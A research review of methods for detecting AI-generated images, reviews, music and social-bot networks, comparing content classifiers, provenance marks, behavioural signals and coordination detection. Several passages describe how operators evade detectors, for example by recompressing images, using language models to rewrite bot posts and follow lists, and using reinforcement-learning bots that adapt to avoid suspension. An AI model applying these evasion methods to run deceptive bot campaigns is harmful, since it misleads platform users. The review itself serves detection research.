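Images on social networks have usually lost some detail because platforms shrink and recompress uploads. Pandey found that one resize followed by one JPEG save, or a mild blur, reduced his trained detectors' detection rate for AI images by 19 to 27 percentage points. A detector that relied more on what the picture shows lost at most 8 points. Under the strongest JPEG compression that Jiang and colleagues tried, accuracy dropped from 93% to 78% for LTD, from 76% to 55% for ForgeLens, and from 96% to 89% for their own detector, which was the best.

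Researchers now routinely include altered content in their tests. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Boulila, Qu and Li, 2026) describes a public competition with images from 42 generators and 36 types of alteration. The competition drew 511 registrants, and 20 teams submitted valid final entries.

Image benchmarks can also be misleading by accident. Chameleon, a popular collection of images from the web, was meant to be a realistic test. Pandey found that every genuine image in it is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 AI images is. A program that only measured width would score almost perfectly. On another benchmark, Pandey's detector beat a rival by 4.4 points when he shrank the genuine photographs to the size of the AI images, but lost by 9.7 points when he cropped them to that size instead. Small differences between image detectors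 in published comparisons are therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the testers controlled for size and file format.

### Provenance marks

A platform can check for marks that a generator or camera adds on purpose, instead of looking for accidental traces. The two main kinds are signed records and watermarks. C2PA is a standard for signed records from a coalition of technology and media companies that includes Adobe and Microsoft. Software that follows it attaches a digitally signed record to a file, stating which tool made the file and any later edits. The signature makes tampering with the record detectable. SynthID, Google's watermark, changes the content itself in ways too faint for people to notice but that Google's software can detect, even after some compression or cropping.

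If a platform finds a provenance mark in a file, the mark is strong evidence of the file's origin, but it does not prove that the person behind the account exists. A C2PA record from a camera supports a photographer's claim to have taken a picture, and a SynthID watermark indicates that a Google model produced at least part of a file.

The lack of a mark is much weaker evidence. Many generators add none, including open models that anybody can run at home, and most existing photographs have none either. A C2PA record also disappears when somebody takes a screenshot or a platform strips the metadata from an upload.

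Suppose that half the images on a site are AI-made, 60% of those carry a readable mark, and no genuine photograph has an AI mark. The chance that an unmarked image is AI-made is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50), or 29%, so a missing mark is mildly reassuring. But an operator who wants to pass as human will prefer a generator that adds no marks. If only 5% of the AI images carry one, the chance is 49%, almost the same as the 50% before the check. Marks are therefore useful for sorting the work of people who have no reason to hide their tools. Afchar and colleagues similarly think that watermarks in music could stop most casual users from passing off AI tracks but are far from flawless.

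### Short reviews and long documents

Reviews are hard for text classifiers because they are so short. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people or chatbots could recognise AI-written reviews. The study used 25 genuine Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 written by ChatGPT o1, which was told to imitate the style of real customers. The genuine reviews averaged 36 words and the fake ones 66.

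The 288 participants, all adults living in the United Kingdom, judged every review and were right 50.8% of the time. They labeled 65.8% of the genuine reviews and 64.2% of the fake ones as genuine. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, and more confident participants were no more accurate.

Seven chatbots did no better, with accuracies from 35.6% to 50%. On average, they identified about 9% of the fake reviews. Grok-3 classified every review as genuine, and ChatGPT o1 identified about 1% of the reviews it wrote itself. The chatbots tended to classify longer reviews as genuine. People tended to distrust reviews with high ratings, which made them better at spotting positive fake reviews but worse at recognising genuine positive ones.

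The study's subtitle calls such reviews "indistinguishable to humans and machines", but the claim about machines is too broad. Meng and colleagues tested chatbots that received a question but no training for the task, and did not test a trained content classifier. They cite a 2022 study in which a trained model did well on fake reviews that people could not recognise, and other work in which such models failed on text from an unknown generator. Fifty reviews from one product category are too few to settle the matter.

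Classifiers are much more reliable on longer documents. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the AI-written texts. Gemini is a general-purpose model like the seven chatbots that failed on the reviews, so being a general-purpose model does not explain their failure. But Gemini 4 Carbon is over a year newer than the chatbots Meng and colleagues tested, the texts it classified were more than ten times as long, and the fake reviews given to the chatbots deliberately contained typing errors and slang. These two results do not show how much each difference contributed.

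Longer samples probably make classifiers more accurate, as averaging over many posts does. Liu and colleagues found that classifiers did better on 30-second music excerpts than on 10-second ones.

### Blind tests with listeners

The most quoted result on whether people can recognise AI music comes from an Ipsos poll that Deezer (2025) commissioned. In October 2025, 9,000 adults in eight countries listened to three tracks, two of them AI-made, and judged whether each was AI-generated. Deezer reported that 97% "couldn't tell the difference".

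That description overstates the result because, as *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* points out, anyone who misjudged even one of the three tracks counted as failing. Someone guessing at random would get all three right one time in eight, and so would fail 87.5% of the time. Respondents did worse. If they judged each track independently and equally well, a 3% pass rate would mean they were right about 31% of the time per track. The clips seem to have consistently misled people, rather than just leaving them unsure.

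The choice of clips may explain this. All three were rock, and the genuine one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). A survey with three clips cannot show how well listeners would do on music in general. A study that Scientific American described used thousands of songs from a Reddit forum where people post music made with Suno. Participants heard songs in pairs and correctly picked the AI-made one 53% of the time, though they did better when the two songs were similar in style.

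These tests measure what people can tell from the content alone, but the listeners who doubted The Velvet Sundown had evidence besides the music.

### Genuine authors whom classifiers wrongly flag

The main criticism of content classifiers is that they flag real people's work as machine-made. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven text detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English language test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but they nearly always classified essays by American eighth-graders correctly. Most of the detectors measured how predictable the wording was, since machine text tended to be more predictable. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their sentences more predictable too.

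Text classifiers have improved greatly since then. Pangram made no mistakes on the 9,687 human-written English texts in the tests by Desai and colleagues, so its false positive rate for similar texts is very probably below about 0.03%, or one in 3,200. (The usual rule is to divide 3 by the number of cases.) This limit applies only to the mixture of writers in the sample. If a particular group, such as beginners in English, had contributed 100 of the texts, the false positive rate for that group could still be as high as 3%. The old finding no longer describes the best classifiers, but it is still a good reason to test each group separately.

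Music classifiers have a much more serious problem, which is that they often flag human-made tracks as synthetic. Liu and colleagues tested their trained classifiers on 8,672 human-made tracks that musicians had uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, years before the current generators existed. Several of the neural networks had made almost no mistakes on genuine music in the main test, but the best of them on these older tracks, AST, wrongly flagged 20%. Deezer's peak-based method wrongly flagged 5.6%, and most of the other classifiers wrongly flagged more than 40%. The networks had probably learned what genuine music sounds like from two particular collections, so they often flagged recordings from elsewhere. Resemble AI, one of two commercial products in the study, wrongly flagged 71% of genuine tracks even in the main test, although its makers designed it mainly to detect fake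 speech.

Despite its low figure, the peak-based method missed nearly all AI tracks after changes to pitch or tempo. AST withstood those changes but wrongly flagged one in five genuine musicians. Deezer reports in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that the system it uses on its own platform wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks, but Liu and colleagues did not test that system.

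Image classifiers often wrongly flag poor-quality photographs. Decoding makes an image slightly smoother, so a classifier can learn to treat smoothness as a sign that an image is artificial. Pandey found that, without a correction for this, detectors of this type wrongly flagged 13–40% of blurred genuine photographs. Adding blurred photographs to the training data as examples of genuine images brought the rate back to about the intended 5%.

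A classifier based on known traces can also show which peaks it matched and at what frequencies, so a wrongly flagged musician or an independent engineer can check the recording and dispute the match. A neural network usually provides only a score. Dugelay and colleagues still advise against automatic penalties based on their own classifier, because a wrong accusation can permanently damage a musician's income and reputation. They want a person to review each case and platforms to state which uses of AI a flag covers, since many genuine musicians now use AI for part of their work.

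## Experiments that test both approaches on the same accounts

To learn whether examining behavior works better than examining content, researchers have to test both approaches on the same accounts, reviewers or products. They have done this for reviews on Yelp and Amazon and for accounts on Twitter. Behavior beat content in most of these experiments, and combining the two usually beat either alone. But the gap between behavior and content ranges from nothing to almost 20 percentage points, and much of that variation probably comes from how the researchers decided which cases were fake.

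### Yelp's filtered reviews

Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, hides reviews that its software flags as suspicious but still lets anyone read them. *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) treats the hidden reviews as fake and the rest as genuine. Its dataset contains about 64,000 reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in Chicago, of which Yelp had hidden 14%. People wrote these reviews long before current AI, so the text classifier had to recognise the wording of dishonest reviewers rather than machines.

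One classifier used only the words and word pairs in a review. Another used five measurements of the reviewer: the most reviews they had written in one day, the share of their ratings that were positive, the average length of their reviews, how much their ratings differed from other people's, and how similar their reviews were to each other. The researchers trained and tested both on equal numbers of hidden and visible reviews. The last three columns below cover hotels and are calculated from the researchers' figures. The final column assumes the real share of hidden reviews, 14%.

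| Evidence | Accuracy, hotels | Accuracy, restaurants | Hidden reviews caught | Visible reviews wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 64.4% | 67.8% | 80% | 51% | 20% |
| Reviewer behavior | 83.2% | 82.8% | 85% | 19% | 43% |
| Both | 84.8% | 86.1% | 83% | 13% | 52% |

The poor result for words was surprising because Ott and colleagues had reported about 90% accuracy with the same method in 2011. Their fake reviews came from online workers paid a dollar each to praise a Chicago hotel. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated that experiment and got 89%. But when they trained the classifier on the paid workers' reviews and tested it on Yelp's, its accuracy was only 53–55%, barely better than guessing. The workers' vocabulary differed from that of genuine reviewers more than twice as much as the vocabulary of Yelp's hidden reviews did. Professional fake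 reviewers apparently imitate customers better than workers paid for a single review.

Text-only research has continued since then. In *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains*, Liu and Poesio (2025) used language models to generate extra training reviews, which improved accuracy by 8.3 points on a Yelp dataset and 10.9 points on an Amazon dataset. They did not compare these gains with those from adding data on reviewer behavior.

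There are two reasons to discount the advantage of behavior on Yelp. The first is that Mukherjee and colleagues count the length of a reviewer's reviews and their similarity to each other as behavior, although both come from the text. Review length was also the most useful of the five measurements. Without it, the combined classifier's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 79.7% for hotels and from 86.1% to 81.8% for restaurants. An operator with a language model can now write longer and more varied reviews at almost no cost.

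The other reason is that the "fake" label came from Yelp's own filter. If the filter hides reviews because of how the reviewer behaves, a classifier based on behavior will agree with it whether or not the filter is right. Kamerer's *Understanding the Yelp review filter* found that the filter probably does work this way. Characteristics of the reviewer, but not of the review, predicted whether Yelp hid it, and the filter was much more likely to hide reviews by occasional, isolated users than by prolific ones.

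Mukherjee and colleagues defend the labels by noting that reviewers whose reviews Yelp hid behaved strangely. Three quarters of them had written six or more reviews in a single day, while 90% of other reviewers had never written more than three. But a filter that selects for strange behavior would produce this pattern even if some of the reviewers it flagged were honest. The experiment is good evidence about how Yelp filtered reviews, but weaker evidence about which signals reveal a fake.

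### Amazon products with paid reviews

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* by finding out directly who was buying reviews. Sellers on Amazon recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups and typically refund the purchase price once a five-star review appears. Research assistants visited these groups every week from October 2019 to June 2020 and recorded a random sample of about 1,500 products. For comparison, the researchers chose 2,714 competing products that appeared beside the sampled ones in Amazon's search results.

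They then linked any two products that had a reviewer in common. An ordinary product draws its reviewers from millions of customers, so it rarely shares them with another product. Sellers who buy reviews get them from a much smaller group of people, so their products end up closely linked. The most useful measurement was the clustering coefficient, which is how often two products that each share reviewers with a third also share reviewers with each other.

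The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on each kind of evidence. They used 80% of the products for training and the rest for testing.

| Evidence | ROC-AUC | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 0.890 | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and other review data | 0.874 | 75% | 14% |
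| Review text | 0.857 | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34% | 21% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 83% | 12% |

Shared reviewers were the best single kind of evidence, but they were only slightly better than text, and combining all the evidence helped more than choosing one over the other. At the thresholds He and colleagues used, the text classifier wrongly flagged less than half as many products as shared reviewers did. They say the reviewer network's high catch rate matters to platforms that want to avoid false positives, but a catch rate does not measure false positives. If 10% of products on a site had bought reviews, about 47% of the text classifier's flags would be right, compared with 35% of those based on shared reviewers. A platform could raise the threshold for shared reviewers to get fewer, more reliable flags. Some of the competitors may also have bought reviews without appearing in the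 sample, so some of the flags counted as wrong may have been right.

He and colleagues also tried to find review buyers without any labels. They sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups by their reviewer links and other review data. Two groups, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of the suspected review buyers. This is weaker evidence than the first test because their own classifier had flagged the suspects using the same kinds of data as the sorting.

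They favor shared reviewers as a signal mainly because a seller can easily ask for different wording or timing but cannot easily find new people. They did not test this with sellers who were trying to hide the links. Sellers could avoid the signal if no reviewer ever worked for more than one of them, but this would require far more reviewers or invented accounts. The signal also detects paid reviews rather than synthetic personas. These reviewers bought the product and were refunded, so they are probably real people.

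He and colleagues advise against banning the sellers that such a detector flags, because some would be innocent and a seller could get a competitor banned by buying reviews for the competitor's products. They suggest moving suspected products down the search results instead, which would remove the profit from buying reviews.

### Account history and content on Twitter

Katyal compared the two approaches on 2,432 Twitter accounts, of which 1,045 were bots. He built three random forests, one using 24 measurements of an account's history and profile, one using 12 measurements of its content, and one using all 36. He trained each on four fifths of the accounts and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every account was tested once. The average ROC-AUC was 0.977 for history and profile, 0.830 for content, and 0.981 for both together.

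He measured error rates on a separate test group of 730 accounts. The last column below shows what those rates would mean on a platform where 5% of accounts are bots.

| Evidence | Bots missed | Genuine accounts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 32.2% | 13.0% | 22% |
| Account history | 11.8% | 3.4% | 58% |
| Both | 10.2% | 2.2% | 69% |

Even a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.98 would therefore be wrong about four in ten of the accounts it flagged. Adding content hardly changes the ROC-AUC, but it reduces wrongly flagged accounts in the test group from 14 to 9. A difference of five accounts is too small to be sure the improvement is real, but a real one would matter a lot to a platform where most accounts are genuine.

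Katyal then simulated operators who try to disguise their bots' posts. In the milder test, a program edited the surface features of every bot post to resemble those of human posts. In the harsher test, he replaced the bots' content measurements with values drawn from human accounts.

| Evidence | ROC-AUC, original posts | ROC-AUC, edited posts | ROC-AUC, human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
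| Account history | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

In the harsher test, content did slightly worse than guessing, and the combined detector did a little worse than account history alone. Katyal concludes that platforms should rely mainly on account history and use content as supporting evidence.

### How much the Twitter result supports

The 0.981 figure could not change in these tests, because the simulated operator could alter only text and none of the 24 account measurements depends on the text of posts. The collapse of the content-based approach in the harsher test was also nearly certain, because replacing every content measurement with a human value removes everything in those measurements that distinguished the bots. Katyal describes the two tests as a lower and an upper bound on the damage a language model could do. They are a reasonable guide to how the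 content-based approach might fail, but they provide no evidence that account history would still identify bots if an operator tried to fake it.

The content detector was also a weak baseline. It used only an account's biography and one post, and it measured features such as length, links, hashtags and exclamation marks, not wording or meaning. A modern text classifier given many posts from each account has far more information to use.

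The accounts date from 2017 and 2018, before operators had today's language models, and Katyal did not use a language model to rewrite the posts. About 46% of the human accounts had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. Twitter did not sell the badge at the time, but its successor, X, has since late 2022. The detector did not depend on the badge, since removing it and the other five measurements of how fully a profile is filled in lowered the ROC-AUC by only 0.001. The larger problem is that so many of the human accounts were verified and that they had gained an average of 741 followers per day. Famous people are easier to tell from bots than ordinary users are, so the false positive rate for ordinary users could be well above 3.4%.

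Katyal's results for less active accounts provide some evidence of this. In the quarter of the test group with the fewest posts, the ROC-AUC for account history was still high at 0.957, but lower than the 0.996 in the third quarter. Content did much worse on the least active accounts, at 0.782.

Katyal also applied the detector to 100 accounts from TwiBot-20, a newer collection of Twitter accounts. It rated 16 of them as more likely than not to be bots. The highest-scoring accounts had near-empty profiles and strings of digits in their names. He had no labels for these accounts, so he could not check how many of the 16 were bots.

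### Detecting AI bots from their posts

By contrast, Trokhymovych and colleagues argue that an AI bot is defined by the content it produces, and that older detectors, which rely mainly on account data, miss sophisticated AI bots. Their experiment tests how well content alone can identify them.

The researchers had two language models write posts in the style of 6,326 real Reddit and Telegram users, in 17 languages, and trained classifiers on pairs of real and imitated posts. The best classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.969 on new posts of the same kind. On real Twitter bots, averaging scores over all of an account's posts raised the ROC-AUC from about 0.72 to as much as 0.989. Existing classifiers did much worse on the same Twitter accounts; Binoculars, which needs no training, reached only 0.688 after averaging.

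Their training method is probably the main reason for the difference. Classifiers trained on posts that a machine had reworded or expanded were nearly perfect on similar posts, but scored only 0.58–0.62 on single posts by the Twitter bots. Imitations of particular people seem closer to what bots actually publish.

The tests also show how much an operator would gain from better imitation. The table gives the ROC-AUC on single posts for the best trained classifier and for Binoculars.

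| Posts | Trained classifier | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| From the smaller language model | 0.978 | 0.727 |
| From the larger language model | 0.961 | 0.607 |
| Written without the user's earlier conversations | 0.986 | 0.681 |
| Written with them | 0.953 | 0.650 |

These losses are small for the trained classifier, but its training data included posts from the same two models. An operator can use a model missing from that data, and Trokhymovych and colleagues say that developers need to keep adding output from the newest models. The trained classifier also did worse on short posts, reaching 0.920 on those under 50 characters and 0.990 on those over 150. In Chinese it reached only 0.733.

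The 0.989 came from bots that had openly revealed themselves. These bots also date from before AI text reached its current quality, and Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their classifiers may struggle with more advanced ones. The figure is the best of three versions of the classifier, and the other two reached 0.941 and 0.972. The researchers did not test account behavior on these bots, so the experiment shows that content can identify them but not whether behavior could.

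### Detectors that combine both

In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of evidence on two large collections of Twitter accounts. They trained versions of ChatGPT on 1,000 labelled accounts, using different information for each version, and combined the predictions of five versions by vote.

| Information | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|
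| Posts | 76.7% | 72.7% |
| Account data | 81.2% | 72.4% |
| Posts and account data | 86.2% | 72.1% |
| Vote of five versions, including the accounts followed and following | 89.9% | 76.9% |

Account data beat posts by 4.5 points on the older collection and tied with them on the newer one. The vote did best on both, which suggests that the versions made somewhat different mistakes. Accuracy on TwiBot-22 was much lower for every kind of information, so Katyal's 0.977 may partly reflect a set of accounts that was easy to classify.

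TRACE-Bot (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a newer detector designed for bots that use language models, and it scores much higher. It combines profile information, such as the name, biography, follower count and opening date; the order in which an account posts, reposts and replies; and scores from two AI-text detectors for each post. It measures how much the sequence of actions can be compressed, because automated accounts tend to repeat themselves.

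Wang and colleagues tested it on the Twitter bots that Trokhymovych and colleagues also used, and its accuracy was 98.5%. On BotSim-24, a set of accounts from a simulated social network, its accuracy was 97.5%. They then removed parts of the data to find out what each part contributed.

| Data | Twitter accounts | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile information only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
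| Order of posts, reposts and replies only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Everything except profile information | 92.8% | 78.3% |

Profile information alone did as well as the full detector on the Twitter accounts and better on the simulated ones, so adding the other data did not improve detection. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present the results as support for combining text and behavior.

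That profile result is suspiciously good, and the origin of the human accounts may explain it. The Twitter bots come from a 2023 collection, while the human accounts come from collections made between 2017 and 2019. Any account opened after 2019 must therefore be a bot, and the detector could learn this from the opening date. The researchers did not test the detector without the opening date. On the simulated network, the profiles may likewise differ because of how the simulation created them. TRACE-Bot could be considerably less accurate on real bots and humans from the same period.

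These experiments suggest that combining evidence helps most when each kind is moderately accurate on its own. Combining raised the ROC-AUC from 0.890 to 0.932 for Amazon products and accuracy from 81.2% to 89.9% on TwiBot-20. When one kind of evidence is already nearly perfect on the test data, as in Katyal's experiment and Wang's, there is little left to gain. Those two experiments also have the most doubtful data, so combining evidence is more likely to help a real platform than their results imply.

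### Why the results differ

Researchers cannot ask an operator which accounts are fake, so they need other evidence to label them. That evidence is often similar to what one of the two approaches uses, which gives that approach an advantage.

| Experiment | Why a case counts as fake | Content alone | Behavior alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, restaurants | Yelp's filter hid the review | 67.8% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
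| He and colleagues | The seller sought paid reviews on Facebook | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.932 |
| Katyal | Somebody examined the profile and judged it a bot's | 0.830 | 0.977 | 0.981 |
| Trokhymovych and colleagues, Twitter | The account posted a message that revealed it | 0.989 | Not tested | Not tested |

(The figures for Yelp are accuracy and the others are ROC-AUC. The combined figure for Amazon also includes images.)

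Labels based on profiles favor detectors that use profile data. Bots that revealed themselves in a post may also have been careless in their other posts, which would favor content classifiers. Only the labels of He and colleagues come from outside the platform and have no obvious connection to either kind of evidence. Their experiment is therefore the fairest comparison of the four, and in it the reviewer network outperformed the text classifier by only 0.033. The text classifier relied on the thousand most distinctive words in the reviews, so a newer one might close the gap. But the sellers were paying people to write, and AI could make the text harder to classify.

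Katyal's detector also had less content from each account, one post and a biography, while Trokhymovych and colleagues had many posts. Content classifiers improve with more posts, so the two results are compatible, at least for bots that do not hide well.

The two positions also overlap. Katyal would still use content to judge accounts that have little activity or that spent years building a normal history. Trokhymovych and colleagues expect that adding account data and posting patterns to their text scores would improve detection.

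### Operators who can change both

None of these comparisons lets the operator change text and behavior together in response to the detector, as a real operator can, though two experiments come close.

Feng and colleagues used language models to rewrite bots' posts and to choose which accounts the bots should follow or unfollow. These changes reduced the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%, though detectors built on language models held up better. The experiment shows that the list of accounts a bot follows, which is part of its behavioral footprint, is nearly as easy to change as its text. The researchers left account age and follower numbers alone because a language model cannot easily change them, so the experiment does not test the measurements that mattered most to Katyal's detector, such as account age.

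In the other experiment, software learned to avoid a detector by changing its bots' behavior. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from a five-day trial on a social network built for research. Four programs each controlled 20 bots and promoted a political or scientific opinion to 225 recruited people. The programs earned points for gaining followers and shifting opinions, and lost points when a detector based on behavior suspended their bots. They could change when and how often a bot posted, whom it followed and whether it stayed inactive. Each program also had 15 reserve bots to replace suspended ones.

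La Gatta and colleagues found that combining human participants' reports with AI detectors' predictions worked better than either alone. User reports may help against adaptive bots because an operator cannot test a post on every reader in advance. However, only 86 of the 225 people participated actively, and some subgroup results are hard to believe. The 72 active participants with a master's degree or higher had an F1 score (a measure of detection from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed bots and false reports) of 0.068, while the 14 without one scored 0.542. The bots also had little control over their text beyond how positive a post was.

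A full test would let the operator control the writing, timing, follow lists and choice of accounts at the same time, including older accounts bought from a seller. It would include economic signals, which none of these experiments do because platforms and payment processors hold the data. It would also measure what the operator gives up to avoid detection, as well as how many accounts the detector catches. The scoring in the five-day trial does part of this by weighing influence against suspensions. Detection accuracy alone would not distinguish a campaign that hides without giving anything up from one that hides by reaching only a tenth of its audience.

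## Field studies of social bot networks

Studies of bot networks on live platforms are the best evidence of how operators adapt, because operators there can change anything about their accounts. However, these studies cover only the networks that somebody found.

### Bots that passed as people

A losing candidate in a mayoral election in Rome hired a marketing firm that used almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts. Each had a stolen photograph, an invented biography and thousands of followers, most of them genuine users. The accounts posted a few quotations, songs or videos a day, but they all reposted each of the candidate's posts within minutes. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) examines this network and two others, one with 3,457 accounts promoting a phone app and one with 464 accounts advertising products on Amazon.

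Over 95% of the accounts in each network were still active years after they opened, about the same share as among genuine users. Twitter had suspended 73.5% of the cruder fake followers that the researchers had bought for comparison. The researchers also paid 247 people to classify accounts. These people recognised 91% of older types of spambot but only 24% of the new ones.

Existing detectors had mixed results. The table shows the share of bots each one caught and, in brackets, the share of genuine accounts it wrongly flagged.

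| Detector | What it examines | Rome network | Amazon network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot | One account at a time | 21% (8%) | 95% (2%) |
| A 2013 classifier for evolving spambots | One account at a time | 17% (14%) | 41% (15%) |
| Grouping by links, hashtags, mentions and reposts | Similarity between accounts | 94% (6%) | 94% (9%) |
| Digital DNA | Similarity between accounts | 97% (2%) | 86% (0%) |

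BotOrNot, the forerunner of the widely used detector Botometer, scored each account on more than 1,000 features. It missed most of the Rome bots but caught nearly all the Amazon ones, so judging accounts individually still worked in some cases. The two methods that compared accounts with one another did well on both networks. One of them, Digital DNA, writes each account's actions as a string of letters and flags accounts whose strings share a suspiciously long stretch.

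The test favors these two methods because Cresci and colleagues had identified the bots by comparing accounts with each other. They had also invented Digital DNA. Their main argument, which does not depend on the test, is that a large group of bots has a common goal and leaves traces when working towards it, however convincing each bot is.

### The fox8 botnet

Language models sometimes refuse a request and explain that they are AI. An operator who posts a model's output without checking it may publish the refusal. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found it in posts from 9,112 accounts. They examined 100 of these accounts, and about three quarters seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Several of the others linked to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets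 and had opened within two days of each other. The researchers then collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three sites. These accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and the researchers named the network fox8 after one of the sites.

Trokhymovych et al. and Wang et al. later tested their detectors on these bots. The accounts posted stolen selfies and a balanced mix of original posts, replies and reposts, and most were over seven years old. Botometer rated nearly all of them as human, which is less surprising given that it was trained before ChatGPT existed.

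Content classifiers also did badly. GPTZero, a commercial product, gave scores near zero even to the refusal messages. A classifier from OpenAI looked better, reaching an F1 score of 0.84 when the researchers averaged its scores over each account's posts. But the same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts (41%). Yang and Menczer examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted only one or two very short messages, and phrases such as "thank you" scored above the threshold. OpenAI has since withdrawn the classifier. The classifiers that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained are far better at identifying these bots, but nobody has reported a similar check on random accounts.

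The accounts' relationships with each other were much more revealing. Each followed about 13 others in the network on average, with little variation, whereas real users' follower counts vary widely. Two fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as two accounts outside the network that had posted the same phrase.

The refusal messages were a careless mistake, and Yang and Menczer expected later operators to filter them out. The shared links were harder to give up because promoting those sites was apparently part of the network's purpose.

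### How coordination detection works

Most methods for finding coordinated accounts follow the same steps:

1. Record what each account did, such as which links it shared, which posts it reposted, or in which five-minute periods it posted.
2. Give each of these items a weight that is higher if few accounts share it. A common choice is the number of times the account used the item, multiplied by ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item.
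3. Calculate the similarity between every two accounts. If a and b are the two accounts' lists of weights, their similarity is Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²). This is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they have the same items in the same proportions.
4. Keep only the accounts or connections whose similarity is too high for chance.
5. Examine the clusters that remain, including their names, pictures and posts.

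For example, suppose that each of 1,000 accounts shares two links, a popular one shared by 500 accounts and an obscure one shared by ten. The popular link has a weight of ln(1,000/500) = 0.69, and the obscure link has a weight of ln(1,000/10) = 4.61. Two accounts have a similarity of 0.02 if they have only the popular link in common and 0.98 if they have only the obscure link in common.

In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to about 793,000 videos on the 2024 US presidential election, posted by 238,000 accounts in August and September 2024. They tried several signals separately.

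| Signal | What remained after step 4 |
|---|---|
| The same hashtags in the same order | 68 accounts in August, all connected to each other, and a similar cluster of 68 in September |
| Links to the same website | 16 accounts in August and 33 in September, all promoting one film |
| Posting at the same times | Four clusters in August, promoting a candidate, supposed news, merchandise and stock market videos |
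| Similar comments | People with strong opinions who had watched the same videos |
| Similar speech in videos | A dense mass of accounts that had reused the same news clips |
| Replies, and videos combined with other users' videos | Ordinary supporters of one side or the other |

Manual inspection supported the first three signals. In the August hashtag cluster, every username began with the same candidate's name, the videos had identical watermarks, and the accounts posted within five minutes of each other. More than a third of the videos had AI-generated voices. In September, 21 of the 68 accounts were named "user" followed by a long number.

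This last step is essential because a threshold such as "the top 2% of accounts", which the researchers used for hashtags, selects some accounts whether or not a campaign exists. Accounts that share an interest can also look coordinated. In the Rome study, only half of the accounts that reposted the candidate were bots.

Coordinated accounts do not necessarily present invented people. In the merchandise cluster, the same person appeared in every video, so a real seller may have been running many accounts. Luceri and colleagues report that TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the accounts they found. They see this as a gap in enforcement, but they had no independent confirmation of who ran the accounts. Their strict thresholds probably also missed weaker campaigns.

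### When AI gives each account different words

Copied messages are easy to find, but AI makes copying unnecessary. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured the effect in *TeleTwin* by planting AI-written campaigns among 1.07 million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels. The messages dated from March to August 2025, during the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. The researchers therefore knew exactly which messages belonged to the campaigns.

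Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign varied its wording, spread out its posts or dropped its links. A detector that compared the meaning of messages did better, finding campaigns that posted heavily even when their messages were in different languages, but it missed quieter ones. A campaign that posted less to avoid this detector would presumably also reach fewer people.

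Timing is a weak signal on Telegram even when no one is trying to hide. One in ten ordinary forwards occurred within about two minutes of the original post. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, the channels published about ten times as many messages on the conflict as on a typical day that summer. A detector that treats sudden simultaneous activity as suspicious could have flagged a lot of genuine activity.

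Bots may still behave somewhat alike even if nobody writes them a script. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network in which 10 AI agents promoted a political candidate among 40 agents that played ordinary users. Nobody told the 10 how to work together. When they knew who their teammates were, their messages became more alike and they reposted more of the same content. They coordinated nearly as strongly as when they met regularly to vote on a strategy.

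The simulation suggests that AI-run networks will leave coordination signals, but it provides little evidence of how strong those signals would be in practice, because it was small and its agents were not told to avoid detection. Agents that knew only the goal, and not who their teammates were, also coordinated less.

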